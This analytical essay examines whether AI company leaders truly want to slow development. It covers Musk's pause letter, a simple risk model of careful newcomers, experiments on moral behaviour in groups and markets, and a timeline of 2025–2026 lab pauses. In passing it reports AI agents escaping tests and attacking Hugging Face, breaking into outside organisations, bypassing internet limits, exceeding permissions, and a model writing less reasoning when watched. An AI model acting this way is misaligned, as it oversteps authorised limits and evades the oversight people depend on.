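Musk called for a pause in AI training and founded an AI company in the same month. He incorporated X.AI in Nevada in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). On 29 March, Capelouto (2023) reported in *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* that Musk had joined hundreds of people in calling on AI companies to stop training powerful models for at least six months. The signers said the companies were in an "out-of-control race".

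By April, Musk had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors for his own project. In a May email about Twitter's finances, he wrote that the purchases of GPUs, the chips used for AI, "are necessary" and that xAI would have to pay for them.

In June, Musk said he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause but had wanted to put his support on record. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, notes that others had the same doubt. Google's Sundar Pichai called it "sort of a collective action problem". Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology, said the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America.

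In July, Musk explained why he was building AI himself. He said AGI seemed likely to happen whatever he did, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator could not do much to influence the outcome. He also did not want one company to dominate, according to Hagy (2023) in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing to create a superintelligent A.I.*

Someone who wants a pause only if everyone joins can consistently call for one while still building AI. But Musk started his company without waiting to see whether anyone would agree to pause. The pause would also hardly have slowed him down, because the signers objected only to models more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4, and a new company could have spent the six months catching up. He may have sincerely wanted the pause, but his signature is weak evidence that he would have given anything up for it.

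In December 2025 Musk was still saying that he would prefer a slower pace: "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't," as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's 'AI Nightmares'* (2025). He can slow his own company, though not the whole field. In April 2026 he argued in court that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

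### When does a careful newcomer reduce the danger?

Suppose a careless developer is about to take some decisive step, such as building the first AI that could escape human control. If it does, the chance of disaster is R. A careful newcomer would take the same step with a lower chance of disaster, r. If the newcomer joins the race, it has a chance w of taking the step in the careless developer's place. But it also speeds everyone up, which adds D to the total risk. It makes the world safer only if

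w(R − r) > D

If R is 20%, r is 10% and w is 1/3, the left side is 3.3 percentage points. The total risk then falls from 20% to about 18.7% if the extra speed adds 2 points, but rises to about 21.7% if it adds 5. A newcomer only slightly safer than the careless developer, with an r of 18%, lowers the risk by only 0.7 points, so even a small increase in speed would cancel the benefit.

In a Race to the Top, the newcomer's example also makes the careless developer safer. If it cuts that developer's risk from 20% to 17%, total risk falls by another 2 points, because the careless developer still takes the step two-thirds of the time. The newcomer can then add as much as 5.3 points of risk before it does net harm. Amodei can therefore defend a larger increase in speed than a founder who only hopes to arrive first.

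No one knows the true values, so founders have to estimate r themselves. Most people who start a company to make AI safer will think they are unusually careful, but they cannot all be running the most careful company. Altman wanted to develop advanced AI before Google did. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI as a "third option", according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026).

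Suppose Google begins alone with a 20% risk. Three newcomers join, each adding 2 percentage points through extra speed, and all four companies are then equally likely to take the decisive step. If each newcomer would pose a risk of only 10%, the average across the four companies is 12.5%, and the extra speed brings the total to 18.5%, slightly safer than Google alone. If only one newcomer is that careful and the other two are no better than Google, the total is 23.5%. In that case, all three founders could have used the same argument in good faith and together increased the risk.

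OpenAI's founders soon had such doubts about each other. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis might create. They then told Musk that the company structure under discussion would let him become a dictator himself.

The calculation also changes once a company exists, because much of the speedup it caused has already happened and rivals will not slow back down if its founder has second thoughts. A founder who regrets starting the company may be right that closing it would only help someone more careless. But a reason to keep the company open does not show that it must go as fast as it can.

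### People who think their choice makes no difference

The replacement argument is common outside AI. When members of Parliament wanted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, Britain's foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, told them that other Western countries would fill the gap "with nothing like the same compunctions". Like the founders of AI companies, he was claiming that his side was the careful supplier. Andrew Fastow, the Enron chief financial officer who helped hide the company's losses before it went bankrupt, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

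Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), who give both examples in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how the argument affects behaviour. In Bonn, they offered 124 people, mainly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. The participants watched a video of mice dying in gas, so they knew what taking the money meant, and 46.0% took it. Another 128 people chose in groups of eight. Each could take €10 or refuse it, but if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6% took the money. At least one person did so in every group, so every mouse died. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them all, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

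The gap of about 13 points is moderate, and chance alone would produce one that large about 4% of the time. But the participants' beliefs also fit the explanation. Suppose a participant thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other seven people in her group will all refuse the money. If she refuses too, she gives up €10 for a one-in-four chance of saving the mice, so refusing is worthwhile only if she values their lives at more than €40. Participants who thought they were less likely to make the difference took the money more often. The researchers estimate that about 14% would have refused however little difference their refusal made.

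The participants who felt powerless were mostly right that someone else would take the money if they refused. With 58.6% taking it, the chance that seven random people would all refuse was about 0.2%. Yet the researchers estimate that the average participant valued the lives of eight mice at about €71, so the groups ended up with a result that their members thought was bad.

In another version, people could take €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. They again chose more selfishly in groups, and even more selfishly when they repeated the experiment. When they chose one after another, almost nobody gave after learning that someone before them had taken the money. AI leaders' choices are more like these sequential choices than simultaneous ones, because they can see that their rivals have already released stronger models.

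People may not always excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, found that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm condemned the act. Without such a norm, they were more willing to act selfishly if someone else would do so anyway. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say more cautiously that their data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. People disagree about whether it is wrong to train a stronger AI model, and many admire those who do it. More people would probably agree that it is wrong to release a model known to be dangerous, so a leader might find the excuse less comforting in that case.

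### Does competition itself make people behave worse?

Armin Falk and Nora Szech had published a better-known experiment in 2013, which seemed to show that markets erode moral values. A buyer and a seller could bargain in ten rounds over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. Of the 36 sellers, 72.2% were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 46.0% of people who made a single choice alone. According to Boing Boing's *How markets allow people to violate their moral codes* (2013), Szech explained that people in markets focus on competition and profit, share their guilt with the other trader and see others breaking moral norms too.

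But the market traders had ten chances to accept the money, while the people choosing alone had only one. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading in a market from the effect of having repeated chances, in a study with 666 participants. Participants who accepted a payment of up to 20 Swiss francs stopped a 60-franc donation for surgery on a leprosy patient in India, rather than killing a mouse. The table shows how many were willing to stop the donation for 10 francs or less. In the ten-round versions, the researchers counted each person's lowest price.

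| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made people more likely to accept a low price, but the market made no clear difference once the number of rounds was the same. Part of the repetition effect comes from counting each person's lowest price, since someone with ten chances to lapse is more likely to lapse at least once. But even by each person's typical price, about 57% accepted 10 francs or less in both ten-round versions, compared with about 41% in one round.

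More than half of the people who chose alone ten times changed their price between rounds. In their most generous round, 42.1% would accept 10 francs or less, about the same share as among people who chose only once, but 89.5% would in their least generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one in another, though they did not design the study to test this. A leader who decides every few months whether to hold back a model has many chances to lapse, and a rival may respond to a single lapse by speeding up permanently.

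This criticism does not affect the experiment with groups of eight, because everyone in it chose only once.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They invited independent research teams to design experiments, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs. On average, competition made moral behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had faced competition would have behaved less morally than one who had not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

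The results also varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would slightly improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The researchers found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams rated higher, so we can't assume that AI leaders behave badly simply because they compete. There is better evidence that people behave worse when they think their own restraint would change nothing.

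### From students to chief executives

The percentages from these experiments do not apply to chief executives. People in the groups of eight chose without knowing what the others were doing, and they knew exactly what harm would follow if they took the €10. AI leaders can talk to each other, lobby for laws and take months to decide. They disagree about how likely a disaster is, and most expect AI to do great good, so they do not see building it as a choice between money and morality.

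The experiments also did not test the claim that matters most to AI founders, that they would be safer than whoever took their place. Participants in Bonn could say that the mice would die anyway, but not that they would treat the mice better than the next person would. Someone who believes he is replacing a more dangerous developer may feel obliged to compete, which is a stronger motive than an excuse, though the experiments do not show whether he is right.

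People's restraint depends partly on whether they think it will make a difference, and this probably holds for AI leaders too. If so, a leader who overestimates how determined his rivals are to race will race more readily himself, and he may never find out that he was wrong. In the group experiment, many participants instead overestimated how likely others were to show restraint. A quarter of participants put the chance that everyone else would refuse at more than 35%, although it was close to zero. They would probably have behaved worse if they had known the truth. Better information about rivals can therefore weaken restraint or strengthen it, depending on what the rivals are doing.

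### Coming to believe the argument

Leaders can also change their beliefs to suit their position. A leader who has persuaded herself that the danger is small no longer acts against her own view by racing.

People can come to act against their own stated view without any dishonesty. Ines Vogel, the invented chief executive, thinks there is a 20% chance that her next model will be dangerous. Her staff send her ten equally strong reports, five alarming and five reassuring. Each alarming report should double the odds of danger and each reassuring one should halve them, so the ten together should leave her estimate at 20%. But a false alarm would delay her by months, so she has the alarming reports checked again. Two turn out to be ambiguous, and she sets them aside. Two of the reassuring reports might have looked just as ambiguous, but she never asked anyone to check them. Her estimate falls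 to about 6%, and starting in January now seems reasonable to her.

Sutskever and Brockman admitted something similar in their 2017 email. While negotiating with Musk over a new company, they had not objected to the control he wanted. They had let "the idea of financial return" two or three years away drive their decisions, and had told themselves that their equity was good enough. They compared this with AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They also told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

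The email is unusually good evidence because it was private and unflattering to its writers, but it concerned who would control the company, not how fast the company should go. They also caught the mistake before they signed, so people can sometimes recover from self-persuasion.

Falk and colleagues found little sign of self-persuasion in their experiments. Participants in the groups of eight stated their beliefs just after choosing, so those who took the money might have exaggerated how selfish the others were. To check this, the researchers asked people with nothing at stake to predict the choices in the charity version, and their predictions were very similar to the beliefs of the people who had chosen. But €10 is a weak reason to fool oneself, and the participants had only minutes to do it, whereas Anthropic's founders each hold shares worth billions of dollars and have been defending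 their strategy for years.

Amodei believes that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. According to thezvi, he has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief may still be true, and Amodei says he held it before he founded Anthropic, when he had less to gain from it. But his promise to stop if he changes his mind is less reassuring if his position at Anthropic makes it harder for him to change it.

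Musk's views are less settled. Republic World's *'Was Living In Denial...'* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he said he "was living in denial" about AI, and takes the remark as a sign that he might invest in the technology more and resist it less. Five months later he said he had been having AI nightmares for days in a row and would slow the technology down if he could. If he is telling the truth, he still feels a conflict between his views and his actions.

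Self-persuasion is hard to prove because the leaders with the strongest reasons to fool themselves also have the best information. When a chief executive thinks a model is less dangerous than an outside critic does, she may know more about it. Her senior safety researchers are a better comparison because they see many of the same test results and also own shares, but do not have to defend the company's strategy in public. If they were consistently more worried than she was, greater knowledge would not easily explain her confidence.

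## When did companies slow down, and when did competition win?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs, but it published only a small version and held back the full one because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and false news. Amodei led the research team that built the model, according to the blog Tech Trenches. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay put OpenAI at almost no disadvantage because no rival was selling such a model, but companies had more to lose by waiting once chatbots had customers.

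### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. It presented LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021, but the public couldn't try it until August 2022, and then only in a few restricted demonstrations. Google's 2018 AI principles committed it to testing its systems for safety, but it had not promised to keep chatbots off the market. Its executives chose to wait, partly because chatbots make things up and people expect a search company's answers to be correct. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because its reputation was at greater risk.

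Google lost some of its best engineers because it waited to release a chatbot. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on its chatbots, left in 2021 to found a chatbot company after Google declined to release theirs, according to the Wall Street Journal. Google was not yet losing customers over the delay, because no rival had a popular chatbot either.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a search engine built on an OpenAI model. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The New York Times also reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate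 and dangerous statements. Google replied that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such concerns.

An advertisement for Bard showed it getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. No catastrophe followed, so Google's earlier caution may have been stricter than the chatbots of that period required. It is unclear how much of that caution was concern for the public, because Google also had a commercial reason to wait. A chatbot that answers questions directly can draw people away from the pages on which Google sells advertising. Whatever its reasons, Google stopped waiting when a competitor made delay bad for its business.

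### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). No written policy required the company to hold it back. Anthropic was about a year old and had no product to sell, and its leaders did not want to speed up advances in AI capabilities.

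Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, a week before Google opened Bard. It explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would do less to push the field forward. By waiting, Anthropic had given up a chance to have the first popular chatbot. Nobody can say how much that chance was worth, since ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI.

Anthropic's decision to wait delayed the rush it wanted to avoid by at most the months from the spring to the end of November, when OpenAI set it off. We would expect this if the replacement argument is right. But Anthropic could not have known in the spring how soon a rival would launch, and the extra months might have been worth more if anyone had used them to prepare. Google and Anthropic had both declined to launch first, but both followed soon after OpenAI did.

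### What safety policies allow if a rival goes ahead

Starting in 2023, companies wrote policies that set out when they would stop. The promises Senator Sanders quoted sound unconditional, but some of the policies contained exceptions tied to competitors' actions, and Anthropic's exceptions became broader over time.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed a substantial loosening of its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic would have consulted governments first. In October 2024, the company added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add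 little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI put a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework covers models whose capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology could make existing routes to severe harm easier ("High") or open new ones ("Critical"). If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own required safeguards in that area. It may do so only if it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". It must also share information to support that comparison.

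Rodriguez paraphrases the clause as permission to cut corners if someone else does, which leaves out these conditions. The conditions limit OpenAI, but less than they seem to. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires an 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with a 2. OpenAI could argue that people who want to do harm will use the rival's model, so dropping to a 3 adds little to the overall risk and is still more protective than a 2. Every other company with the same clause could then do the same, leaving their safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful developer.

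OpenAI's leaders adopted the clause under heavy competition. DeepSeek had recently matched the best American models, and the Financial Times reported that same April that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause so far. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to put pressure on its safeguards, but the shorter tests are better evidence that it had already given in to some of that pressure.

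Google DeepMind also wrote in its 2025 framework that its safeguards might protect society only if other developers provided similar protection.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic moved the provision about competitors in its safety policy from a footnote into the main rule. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, no longer contains the 2023 promise to pause if safety procedures fell behind. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company still promised to delay development if it was both leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

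Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its tests had also been less clear than it had hoped, and often could not show whether a model was dangerous. Governments had done little to regulate AI, and a company probably could not reach the highest levels of security without their help. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models.

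The point about less careful rivals repeats the replacement argument. The unclear tests could be a reason to wait, since a company in that position cannot tell whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic instead concluded that it should publish regular risk reports, which help outsiders judge the danger but do not stop a training run.

Under the new rule, Anthropic behaves like the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a delay may seldom be met. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead. It lost no time or revenue by rewriting the rule, but it gave up a commitment that rivals and the public could have held it to.

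### Mythos

Anthropic was already holding back its strongest model, Mythos, when it rewrote the policy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held it back for four months, which Tech Trenches dates from February to June. In April Anthropic announced the model and called it too dangerous for the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations could use it to look for flaws in their own software. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group also gained access on the day of the announcement, despite these restrictions.

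Anthropic decided on the hold because it had discovered a dangerous ability, not because of an accident. It was ahead at the time, and its new policy still called for a delay in that situation. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It lost little revenue because customers kept buying its other models. Sales grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026, and the hold covered much of that quarter.

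The hold also applied only to customers. Anthropic's researchers could still use Mythos to help build its successors, so four months without a general release may not have slowed frontier development by that much, or at all.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents. After its agents escaped from a security test in July and attacked Hugging Face, the company paused the part of reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to an Axios report of 18 August. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Altman was describing this decision when he said it was a good time to slow down.

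OpenAI had promised in 2025 to stop development at a Critical level of risk if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and on 3 September it began to release the model, reserving the strongest hacking abilities for a small group. OpenAI had tightened its security since making that promise and judged that this was enough. The researchers who tested Astra were less sure, according to Rodriguez. The model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. Before the release, the testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether Astra was safe.

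Rivals kept releasing models in those weeks. Meta published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on 10 August. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, and Google released a new Gemini Flash model on 2 September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, although it had paused some work too. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted its outside cyber evaluations and stopped some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in a post on 31 August.

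On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during a training run, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September OpenAI had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stop running them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

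OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised on 28 September. Competitors again went ahead with their own models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though only a limited group could use it at first. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 by late November, so shelving one model delayed it for part of the autumn but did not take it out of the race.

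These pauses were expensive, but they are weak evidence of how fast OpenAI would like to go. It could hardly have continued as before while its agents kept escaping and it faced a Senate investigation. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on test results before any customer had used the model.

Meta delayed a model even though there had been no known accident. Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had postponed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

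### Anthropic's delay from November to January

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic decided to start its next pretraining run in January instead of November, and Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. The model did not exist yet, although some reports described this as a delayed release.

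Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, but Anthropic had decided on it at least five weeks earlier. As Tech Trenches points out, the company told investors in its S-1 of 26 October that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It said there that it wanted to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In the essay, Amodei added that Anthropic also wanted to improve the model's alignment.

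Anthropic has reassigned staff as well as postponing its next training run. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it had already transferred dozens of staff from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and it is now transferring well over 100 people. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built isolated computing environments for its most sensitive model weights. The transfers may slow the company for longer than the delay itself, since not all of those researchers will return to building models in January.

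Smaller experiments continue during the six weeks, and Amodei expects them to win back some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to a Russian report, Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, so six weeks of lost work equal about twelve weeks at the old speed. But even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks in a year and worked at the doubled speed for the other 46, it would make about 77% more progress than in the year before.

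The 14-day rule on using new models to build their successors probably slows Anthropic much less. During the wait, Anthropic may use a new model for safety and security work, and its other researchers can use the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model would make them 10% faster, a two-week wait would set them back about a day and a half, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for the whole industry would set them back six to nine days. If the new model would double their speed, the two-week wait would set them back the full two weeks. The rule therefore has little effect today, but it would start to matter if each model became much better than the last at building the next, which is what Amodei fears. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and that Amodei does not say who checks.

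Anthropic has also paused general releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* suggests that the pause covers all new frontier models and quotes Amodei on "costly delays", but notes that Anthropic kept updating Mythos and Fable. Business Today describes a narrower pause, covering some frontier models until the company gets better at detecting misuse. The narrower description fits the release dates better. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and customers could buy both throughout the delay.

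Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic made all these decisions without waiting for rivals and will judge for itself in January whether to extend the delay. No policy in force required these decisions, since Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone nine months earlier.

### How the market reacted

Reports of how much Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November differ because reporters checked the price at different times of day. Tech Trenches reported a rise of about 7% in the morning, and Profile reported 11.4% at 1.04 pm in New York. The shares closed up $14.57, or 15.9%, at $106.45, according to the Associated Press story in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

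Investors had other reasons to buy that day, so the gain may not have been a reward for the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that track an index must buy the shares in it, whatever their managers think of the company. These funds usually buy near the end of trading, and more than a quarter of the day's gain came after 1.04 pm.

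Other AI shares rose too, and AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes several of them recovering from earlier losses. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* notes that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. They reached a low of $73.85 on 25 November and had risen 24% from it before Amodei published his essay. The Business Times adds that Reuters reported on the same Monday that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, which may also have attracted buyers.

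Anyone who had read the S-1 closely also knew about the delay already. The share price therefore cannot show that investors liked the delay, or even that they did not mind it, since the other news could have hidden a drop caused by the delay. It is some evidence against the idea that investors would panic and sell at any sign of caution.

Investors meanwhile rewarded Google for a stronger model. Alphabet's shares rose 7.35% on November 30 after the investment bank Jefferies ranked Google's Gemini Neon among the best frontier models, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Anthropic's investors may be less patient if Google or OpenAI pulls clearly ahead while Anthropic waits.

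Later prices do not settle the question either. Anthropic's shares rose another 8.3% to $121.04 on 3 December, but Nasdaq announced that day that they would join its Nasdaq 100 index. JPMorgan expects index funds to buy about $12.7 billion of the shares as a result, according to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

### Incident, lead or conviction?

Before the summer of 2026, companies mostly held back when they were ahead. OpenAI had no competitor for GPT-2, Google and Anthropic waited while nobody else had a popular chatbot, and Anthropic thought it was several months ahead with Mythos. A company with a lead loses less by waiting, and it also has more reason to wait, because its model would be the first to introduce a new danger. These cases therefore can't show whether the leaders were cautious or merely had little to lose by waiting.

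In the summer and early autumn, companies mostly slowed after something went wrong. OpenAI's August and September pauses and Anthropic's August pause followed incidents involving their own models, and the pauses covered the kinds of work that had gone wrong. An incident can also change what a leader believes, as the Hugging Face attack did for Amodei, so an incident and a belief can both cause the same pause.

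Anthropic's winter delay is the best candidate for a decision made from conviction. The company had no obligation to wait, reported no incident, and had no secure lead over OpenAI. But circumstances made waiting easier. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), points out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. He also suspects that Chinese companies were falling behind because they found it harder to train on American models' answers. If he is right, Anthropic lost little ground to either, and it and OpenAI came close to slowing together without an agreement. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one generation of models and would not have been ready to start the next in November anyway.

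Meta's delay is slight evidence against the idea that only leaders can wait, because Meta was behind. But a company that is behind may also prefer to blame safety concerns for a late model because that looks better than admitting technical trouble.

Anthropic's delays have become shorter. It held back its first Claude for about a year, Mythos for four months and its next pretraining run for at least six weeks. Progress has sped up, so a week's delay now means giving up more progress than it did in 2022. But a few weeks is still little time for the work the delays are meant to allow, and far less than the extra year or two Amodei has spoken of.

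Every company that paused kept selling its existing models, and most released new ones during the pause. Their rivals Google and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced a comparable halt to training in 2026. United Daily News reported that Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Google may have done so because the model was disappointing, not to slow development.

The record includes only decisions that became public. A company may have abandoned research that looked dangerous and kept quiet so that rivals wouldn't get the idea. Executives may also have rejected many proposals to wait, and outsiders would rarely hear of them. The public learned about the two reviewers who opposed Bard only because someone talked to a newspaper. Companies have an interest in publicising the delays they are proud of, so restraint is probably less common, relative to pressing on, than the known cases suggest.

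| Case | Why | Position against rivals | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google withholds its chatbot, 2021–23 | Reputation, accuracy | Ahead or level | Nearly two years | Released Bard within four months of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic withholds the first Claude, 2022–23 | Not wanting to speed up the field | Ahead or level | About a year | OpenAI launched first |
| OpenAI's clause on competitors, April 2025 | A rival might release a dangerous model | Close race | Still in force when last published | Apparently not used |
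| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Pausing alone might make the world less safe | Close race | Permanent unless rewritten | Delay required only with a lead |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, 2026 | Hacking ability | Several months ahead | Four months | Lost part of its lead, while sales grew |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Escaped agents | Close race | Two weeks or more | Released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
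| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1, September 2026 | More incidents, poor test results | Close race | No end date given | Released GPT-6.2 by late November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Security and alignment | Close race | At least six weeks | Existing models stayed on sale |

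## How can anyone tell whether the preference is real?

The delays of 2026 were too short and involved too little sacrifice to show what AI leaders want. Outsiders can misjudge a leader who wants a slower pace but doesn't say so, or one who publicly asks for it only because asking is useful.

### Why people hide what they want

Preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term, means misstating one's preferences in public because of how others would react. A chief executive might hide caution from her investors or ambition from her safety staff, so the idea gives no reason to assume that leaders are more cautious in private than in public.

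thezvi worries that some recruits, mainly to fit in, say that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. This would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about the practice.

When many people hide the same view, each may conclude that hardly anyone shares it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of college students, who tended to believe they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student. They could not all have been right. Over one semester, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's did not. An engineer who wrongly thinks all her colleagues want to go at full speed might come to want it herself.

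Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether correcting such a mistake changes what people do. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives take a job. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area and, on average, knew half of their group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three-quarters underestimated how many of the others agreed, even though the researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

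The researchers then told half of the men the true number. Each man could choose either an online gift card or a job-matching service for his wife. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the uninformed men. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men's wives. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found one.

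Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether men were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, they gave some a list of political positions and asked only how many they supported. Others got the same list plus the statement about women working. The difference between the two averages gives the share who support the extra statement, without exposing anyone's answer. That share was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

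Researchers could use the same method on AI companies' staff. Suppose one group of employees sees four statements and agrees with 2.1 of them on average. A second group sees the same four plus a fifth, which says that their company should delay its next model even if no rival does, and agrees with 2.5 on average. That would mean about 40% of employees agree with the fifth statement. Researchers couldn't use the method to learn what a handful of chief executives think, because it works only for the averages of large groups.

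Leaders also face an obstacle that the husbands did not. A husband who feared his neighbours' disapproval could act alone once he knew that they agreed with him. Ines Vogel, the invented chief executive, might learn that her rival also wants to slow down and still fear that it will keep racing. Learning what her rival wants would be enough if fear of looking weak were her only reason for keeping quiet.

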